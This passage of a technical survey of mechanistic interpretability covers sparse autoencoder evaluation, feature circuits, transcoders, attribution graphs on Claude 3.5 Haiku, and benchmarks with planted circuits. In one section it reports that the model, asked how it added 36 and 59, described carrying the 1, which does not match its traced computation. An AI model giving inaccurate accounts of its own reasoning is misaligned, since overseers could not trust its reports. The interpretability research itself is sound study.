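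Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted about 1,000 activations of each of four units, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the units activated strongly, the text always fitted the description well. Weaker activations were less specific, and the bridge unit also responded to similar bridges and other monuments. In the terms above, this test measures recall, although the team called it a test of specificity, so a vaguer description such as "famous places" could also pass. The team had chosen these four units because they were easy to interpret.

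McDougall and colleagues used a test that can penalise both kinds of error. A language model is given passages on which a unit fires and passages on which it doesn't, and writes a description. It then uses the description to pick out the passages on which the unit fires from a shuffled list. The difficulty of the test depends on the passages in the list. If a unit fires on only some uses of "stop", the description "the word stop" would still score well unless the list included sentences in which the word appears and the unit doesn't fire. Units that fired rarely tended to score slightly better than those that fired often.

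Gao and colleagues wrote descriptions as patterns of tokens so that they could measure precision with little compute. For each firing, their algorithm finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the unit, then checks which of its tokens can be replaced by any other token. One such pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A low score may mean that the unit has no single meaning, or only that a token pattern cannot express its meaning.

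The researchers also examined randomly chosen firings, not just the strongest. They concluded that a large fraction of the random ones, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. Looking only at a unit's strongest examples therefore makes the unit seem to fit a single meaning better than it does.

Ablation tests learned features without relying on descriptions of them. In GPT-2 small, removing one learned feature changed the scores of an effective 10 to 14 percent of tokens, compared with 60 percent for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. The learned features thus have narrower effects than the coordinates, but this does not show that each effect matches the feature's label.

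### What the reconstruction loses

One measure of an SAE's quality is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always returns the average. For the Claude SAEs it was at most 0.35.

This treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter much more to the model than others. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation and measure the loss on the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

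$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 10 with the residual stream zeroed at one layer, and 2.4 with the SAE inserted there. The SAE recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0), or 95 percent of the loss, even though the model has become much worse. Its typical probability for the correct next token has fallen from 13.5 percent ($e^{-2.0}$) to 9.1 percent ($e^{-2.4}$). The score is high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much, which makes the denominator large. If a milder ablation raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would score 80 percent.

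It is more informative to ask how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the one with the SAE inserted. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. A rise of 0.4 would then leave the model no better than one trained with 1 percent of the compute. Gao and colleagues' SAE recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

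The damage also depends on where the SAE is inserted. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raise the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although their unexplained variance is similar. This makes sense because later layers read everything from the residual stream, while an MLP output is only one of many terms in it. The team finished training some SAEs with a short stage that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, so that the SAE learns what matters for the output.

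An SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly without its units being meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could assign a separate one to every possible activation. Only one unit would be active at a time and the error would be zero, but the dictionary would reveal no structure. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Barez and colleagues add that designs that score better on sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably do better on practical tasks.

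### Dead units, splitting and absorption

Some of a dictionary's units never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead units was 2 percent in their smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which had about 12 million working units out of 34 million. These figures may include some useful units, because a unit for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead.

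Better training has largely solved the problem of dead units. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead units to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized each unit's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead units to reproduce the remaining error. Only 7 percent of their 16 million units were dead, compared with up to 90 percent in SAEs trained without such measures. The Qwen Team used a similar loss term and reports a negligible number of dead units in almost all of its SAEs.

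Splitting is harder to fix. Where a small dictionary has one unit that fires for "bank", a larger one may have separate units for investment banks and river banks. This can be an improvement, but it can also produce units that only detect particular words. *Llama Scope* (2024), which compares dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 units for Llama-3.1-8B, found that larger dictionaries also contain new features. No size is obviously the right one, so the number of units is a poor guide to how many features the model has.

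Absorption makes a unit fail to fire on some inputs that it should fire on, and the unit's best examples don't show these failures. In a case that Barez and colleagues take from Chanin and colleagues, a unit for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a unit for that word fires instead.

Sparsity encourages a single unit to represent two features that occur together. Suppose the activation at "short" contains two perpendicular directions with a strength of 1 each, one for the first letter and one for the word. Two separate units incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single unit along the diagonal rebuilds the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt 2$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Penalising the number of active units instead of their strength does not remove the incentive, because the diagonal uses one unit rather than two. Anyone using the unit for the first letter S as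 a detector would miss "short" without warning. Researchers can find such gaps by training a probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the unit doesn't.

Matryoshka training, which McDougall and colleagues used, is meant to help with both problems. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself, and requires the same of successively larger parts that each include the previous one. A general unit near the start therefore can't stay inactive in cases that a specialised unit near the end covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that this training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws", but the technical paper lists whether it resolves splitting as an open problem.

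### Error that more units do not remove

Gao and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a formula with a constant term fitted the error of their SAEs much better than one without. This suggests that features missing from the dictionary don't account for all of the error, because error from that source should approach zero as the dictionary grows. For a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million units, 32 of them active at a time, the formula gives an unexplained variance of about 30 percent. About 20 percentage points of this would remain however large the SAE. With 128 active units, the constant part would be about 18 points.

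*Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* starts from the same constant term. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse sums of directions, or unstructured noise. Researchers could safely ignore noise, but missing structure could be part of the computation they want to explain. GPT-4's performance drops when the SAE is inserted, so at least some of the total error affects its performance.

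Changing the design removes only part of the error. TopK avoids shrinkage, but Gao and colleagues closed only part of the gap between their ReLU SAEs and TopK by correcting the ReLU SAEs' feature strengths after training.

### Whether the units belong to the model

Two SAEs with the same design and training data can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Barez and colleagues, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, report that such pairs often share fewer than half their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Most units in a large dictionary fire rarely, so the instability affects the features that larger dictionaries are supposed to add. A comparison of two designs is also inconclusive if the difference between them is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same design.

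The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why activations alone may not determine the features. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum is identical to feature 2 active at strength 0.62. An SAE that receives only this vector cannot distinguish the two cases, and sparsity favours the wrong answer, feature 2 alone, because it needs only one unit. Real activations have many more dimensions, so exact coincidences should be rarer, but the same ambiguity arises whenever directions overlap heavily. As a possible remedy, Barez and colleagues describe training the language model together with the SAE and forcing the directions to be nearly perpendicular. This makes the dictionary easier to recover, but the dictionary then describes a modified model.

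Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is composed of features or features are just a convenient way to describe it. They thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single network. This similarity is compatible with the instability between runs if the recurring features are mostly the common ones. It does not justify treating every unit of a large dictionary as one of the model's own variables.

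A dictionary can still be a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. When a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team ranked the learned features by strength and found a highly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. This is a single example, and another SAE might divide Chinese text among its units differently and lead to the same fix, so the success does not show that Qwen computes with that unit.

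## Circuits made of learned features

Attention heads and MLP blocks are awkward circuit nodes because each carries many signals at once. SAE features are more specific, but an SAE doesn't show how they interact. Several groups have tried to map these interactions by building circuits whose nodes are learned features.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and a remainder, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. They kept the remainder in the circuit as an error node. The learned features and the error node add up exactly to the original activation, so rewriting the model this way does not change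 its behaviour.

To find the important nodes, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and scored the model by the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They estimated each node's effect with attribution patching, the gradient approximation behind EAP. This approximation underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they averaged gradients over ten steps, much as EAP-IG does. They estimated the effects of edges in a similar way and kept the nodes and edges whose effects were above a threshold.

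On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, circuits made of learned features needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. The comparison is biased towards the learned features, because one error node restores an entire vector while a neuron restores a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

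A second test avoids this problem. The researchers ablated nodes from the circuit and left everything else running, including all the error nodes. Ablating a few learned features eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The circuit they interpreted in detail handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". In their account, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms everywhere. Others detect the end of the relative clause, and the information about the subject moves there. The circuit has 86 nodes. Shi and colleagues point out that its faithfulness is only 0.21, so the explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

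### Removing a misleading cue

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, which is largely what it did.

The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 learned features. The researchers looked at the texts on which each feature fired, judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession and ablated them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal. All figures are percentages.

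| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 learned features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The neurons did worse even though the researchers used the balanced data to help choose them, which they did not do for the learned features. They had first tried to choose neurons by working out what each one represented, but they could interpret almost none of them.

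This is good evidence that the labels of the learned features were accurate enough to act on. It is weaker evidence about the circuit's edges, because the repair used only the nodes. The researchers had also built the gender cue into the data, and gender is easy to recognise in a biography. A subtler cue might be harder to pick out from 67 features.

### Transcoders and edges that do not depend on the input

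Edges between SAE features are hard to generalise across prompts, because the effect of one feature on another through an MLP block depends on the rest of the input. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the other inputs add up to −3, the neuron stays off and the feature has no effect. If they add up to 1, the neuron outputs 3, of which the feature contributes 2.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP block. Each of its units reads from the block's input through an encoder vector and writes to the block's output through a decoder vector, so no neurons lie in between. If unit $s$ in an early layer has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and unit $t$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$, then the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream is

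$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The number in brackets is the same for every prompt, so if it is 0.5 and $s$ has an activation of 4, $s$ always adds 2 to the input of $t$. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and that the gap widened with scale.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Its units still read from one layer, but they can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

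$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h'_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a_k.$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters the MLP block of layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ approximates that block's output. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for active units.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer, because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph could not show. If the original model works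 that way, the shorter explanation gets the order of the model's steps wrong.

Weights that are the same for every prompt should in principle give a general wiring diagram, but many of them are interference of the kind seen in the toy models of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a unit that promotes names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share linked units that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two units are active together made the list more readable, but it also hides pairs in which one unit consistently suppresses the other, since those units are never active together.

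### How to build an attribution graph

For these reasons, most of the work describes one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million units for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

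Since agreement on half the prompts is not enough to explain any particular one, the researchers correct the replacement model for the prompt they want to study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors of the normalisation steps at the recorded values.
3. Add an error node at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP block's real output and the transcoder's approximation.
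4. Compute the edges. With the nonlinear parts frozen or replaced, the input to each unit is a plain sum of contributions from earlier units, error nodes and token embeddings. An edge is one term in that sum.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
6. Group units that play similar roles on this prompt. Three units that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, for example, can become one node.
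7. Change the activations of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 3, the corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. This match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is correct. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the correction holds only for the given input.

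A better indication is how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. Suppose every node in a two-step graph gets 80 percent of its input from explained sources and the rest from error nodes. The completeness score, which is calculated one step at a time, is 0.8. The replacement score includes only paths that lead all the way back to the words of the prompt, so it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In a graph that the researchers offer as representative, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

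Grouping depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the best-known example, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

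The graph contains two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these two sets of features promote "Austin". The second route runs directly from Dallas to "Austin".

The researchers finalized their feature labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features were largely unchanged and the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

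The researchers then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed stronger interventions.

The Sacramento result is strong evidence that the original model can use a representation of a state to produce its capital. It does not measure how much of the normal answer depends on that route, because a large enough injection can override the shortcut.

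### Rhymes and sums

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the middle of the second line changed as well as its ending, so that it led naturally to "habit". Interventions at other positions had no effect.

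The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the relevant units or the model doesn't always plan ahead. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans a word only if it represents the word before producing it and that representation has a causal effect on the word.

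Addition shows most clearly what individual features do, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another contains a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers ending in 5, which combines with the estimate to give 95.

A unit that combines two numbers in this way receives a sum of one contribution from each number, so if it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No unit can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs an intermediate stage of fairly specific units that works like a lookup table.

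When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. If it had likewise added 6 and 6 when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it would have answered 92, but it answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the first result.

The lookup feature also fires outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, it was active before the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but this does not match the graph.

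The example also shows how unreliable labels can be. The researchers had relied only on sample texts and mistaken the lookup feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They corrected the label by checking the feature against every possible sum, but no comparable set of inputs exists for features such as those involved in refusing a request.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does.

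Some graphs fail because they contain too many error nodes. When a user asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Other graphs fail because their units are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single unit active on all of them. Graphs also omit inactive units, even though a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining a wrong answer about a person may require knowing why those features were inactive.

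The biggest gap comes from step 2. With attention weights frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads attended there. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the search for a matching earlier word, which the early work on two-layer models had explained.

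Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head's attention score for a pair of positions is a product of the two activation vectors and the head's weights. If both vectors are sums of learned features, one can multiply out the score:

$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

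Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the learned features at the current and the earlier position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. Suppose a feature for needing an answer has strength 2 at the current position, a feature for correct answers has strength 3 at an earlier one, and the bracketed term is 0.5. The pair then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge, but there are too many possible routes between distant layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass each layer through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible routes across three layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed SAE features at every layer, which limits each edge to a single step. By doing so, they gave up the linear edges through MLP blocks that had been the reason for using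 transcoders.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from the attention scores at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads take over when one stops attending.

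On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. Moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes obscured the inputs, so it remained unclear how the model identified the correct answer.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this method to a behaviour with safety implications. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test set. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

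The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the model no longer represented the right answer as correct, but the "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in about 93 percent of cases. The second was that some late step reversed the choice, but the heads that normally select the answer were already attending to the wrong option much of the time. The remaining explanation was that something interfered with the attention of those heads.

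The interference came from a feature that is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature interacts negatively, through the answer-selecting heads, with features that detect harmful phrases, which lowers attention to the right answer. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93 percent, as did suppressing it only within the attention computation of some middle-layer heads.

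With two options, 48.1 percent is close to chance. This is more consistent with the finding that the two signals blur the heads' attention than with a mechanism that reliably picks the wrong answer.

Other interventions worked less well. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not consistently help, while strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 percent. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not characterise. They present the study as preliminary, but they did more than most to rule out alternatives before testing the proposed mechanism.

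### Is the mechanism in the model or in the replacement?

Others could test the approach once Anthropic published its tools (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts the graphs, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. In a replication on a simple mechanism, Goodfire reported 59 percent token accuracy with an average of 79 active units. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open software library and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

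Transcoders have had mixed results outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator with transcoders and added no error terms. The images kept their overall composition but lost fine detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier tolerated replacement in its late layers but performed worse when transcoders took over every layer and position. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders did about equally well there.

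These studies replicate the method and measure how well the replacement model imitates the original's behaviour, but they cannot establish that both work in the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain kind in a small model, and argued that a poor transcoder could not be the reason because the replacement matched 98.7 percent of the original's tokens. But a replacement can produce the right token through a different computation, so the high match rate is weaker evidence against a poor transcoder than it appears.

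*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism in biology, because what researchers learn from it applies to the original only as far as the two are alike. It also points out that interventions help because they test the replacement's predictions on the original model. The features for California came from the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement badly misrepresented the original, its predictions should often fail.

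Some successful interventions are not such a test. Ameisen and colleagues held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, arithmetic determines the direct effect of one feature on another, so only effects beyond that layer and on the final output can contradict the graph. They also usually picked the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

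Their broader checks gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) likewise report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects diverged over the following layers. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). Many layers later, they matched much less well, especially in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure.

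In the Dallas and Austin example, the interventions support the broad steps in the original model. They support the individual edges and long chains of edges much less, and these may exist only in the replacement model. Barez and colleagues list how faithfully such proxies match the original model among the field's open problems. Nobody knows the true mechanism in a production model, so a graph can't be checked against it.

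## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by planting a mechanism in a small network and checking whether the method finds it. They can also run it on a network that has learned nothing and check whether the method still finds something.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that gather values from other positions become attention heads. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.

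One of their programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a residual stream with 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input embedding. An MLP block sets one of the other two to 1 if the token is an x and to 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages this number over the positions so far and writes the result to the remaining dimension.

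When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, its success again depended on the ablation. It did poorly when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts and perfectly when they were replaced with zeros. The test with zeros was easier, though, because most activations in a compiled model are already zero. Setting an unused part to zero therefore changes nothing, and even a crude search would discard it.

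To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition, much as the toy models had. However, the parts that were entirely zero remained zero.

### Circuits planted by training

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to carry out known programs. Their method relies on interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to a program and a network in parallel.

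Suppose a program takes four numbers, computes S = a + b and T = c + d, and outputs S × T. On the input (1, 2, 3, 4), S is 3, T is 7 and the output is 21. On (5, 5, 0, 1), S is 10. If we rerun the first input but give S its value from the second, the program outputs 10 × 7 = 70. Suppose someone claims that a certain attention head in a network plays the role of S. If the claim is right, copying that head's activation from the second run into the first should make the network output 70. A network that instead added the products ac, ad, bc and bd would also output 21 on the first input, but copying any combination of those products from the second run would not give 70.

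An earlier training method by Geiger and colleagues penalised a network whenever such a swap gave a different output from the program. The method never intervenes on parts that have no role in the program, and Gupta and colleagues found that some of these parts affected the output in the trained networks. Their stricter version also swaps the activations of those parts and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of the main models until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

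The benchmark contains 86 models. Most carry out small programs such as counting or sorting, and one uses a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC and EAP-IG identified the planted edges about equally well. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because training to a perfect score had left these models with very small gradients. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Those two methods had looked about equally good in an earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits researchers found by hand.

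Even in these tests, the right answer depends somewhat on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts of the network outside the planted circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

The quality of a circuit search is limited by the score that guides it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such score, faithfulness, on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. On one set of prompts they measured faithfulness, which is how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. On another set they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, for one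 task, an acceptable answer). A pair was misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second set.

The researchers collected circuits from four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, and replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. Ranking the circuits by faithfulness put 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs in the wrong order on the pretrained models and 2.5 to 16.2 percent on the planted ones, depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit was behind by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points on the pretrained models and by less than half a point on the planted ones. With 100 test prompts per task, some of the errors may be noise.

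Zero ablation can be far more misleading than replacing activations with those from other prompts. For one InterpBench model, the researchers compared the planted circuit with altered versions of the same size. Zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 71.7 percent of these comparisons, and that circuit was worse by an average of 61 points. Using activations from other prompts favoured the worse circuit in only 1.1 percent.

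Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals makes them compute under unusual conditions. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them, on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted the pair as corrected if any one set worked, so the result is better evidence that distortion can cause a misranking than that it is the main cause.

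They also use only behaviour to judge whether one circuit is better than another, and they measure that behaviour with the rest of the model still replaced. A circuit could reproduce more of the model's answers but resemble the planted mechanism less.

### Language model agents as explainers

Once the right parts have been found, their roles still have to be explained. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave this job to agents built on four language models. The agents received 84 circuits from InterpBench, containing 163 attention heads and MLP blocks, along with a few examples of each model's inputs and outputs. For each part, an agent inspected the activations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal with an intervention. If the proposal failed, the agent could revise and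 retest it, for up to three rounds. It then chose one of five labels for the part, described its role in words, and worked out what the whole circuit was for.

The best agent at labelling parts chose the right label for 79 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common label. The best agent at describing a circuit's task was correct for 83 percent of the circuits. Descriptions of individual parts were much weaker, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

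The task descriptions are a poor test of whether an agent understood the mechanism, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues ran a general coding agent, without the prescribed steps, on 31 of the circuits. It described the tasks as accurately as the structured agent using the same language model. But it performed a causal intervention for only 15 of the circuits, and for four it never loaded the model under study.

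Testing the proposals was the weakest step. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93 percent, though its tests were less convincing.

The researchers also tested three of the agents on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the agents, but these results are a reason to be cautious about rankings from planted circuits.

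### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

Artificial data built from known directions can test learned features, much as a planted circuit tests methods for finding circuits. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 units, and checked how many of the true directions the units matched.

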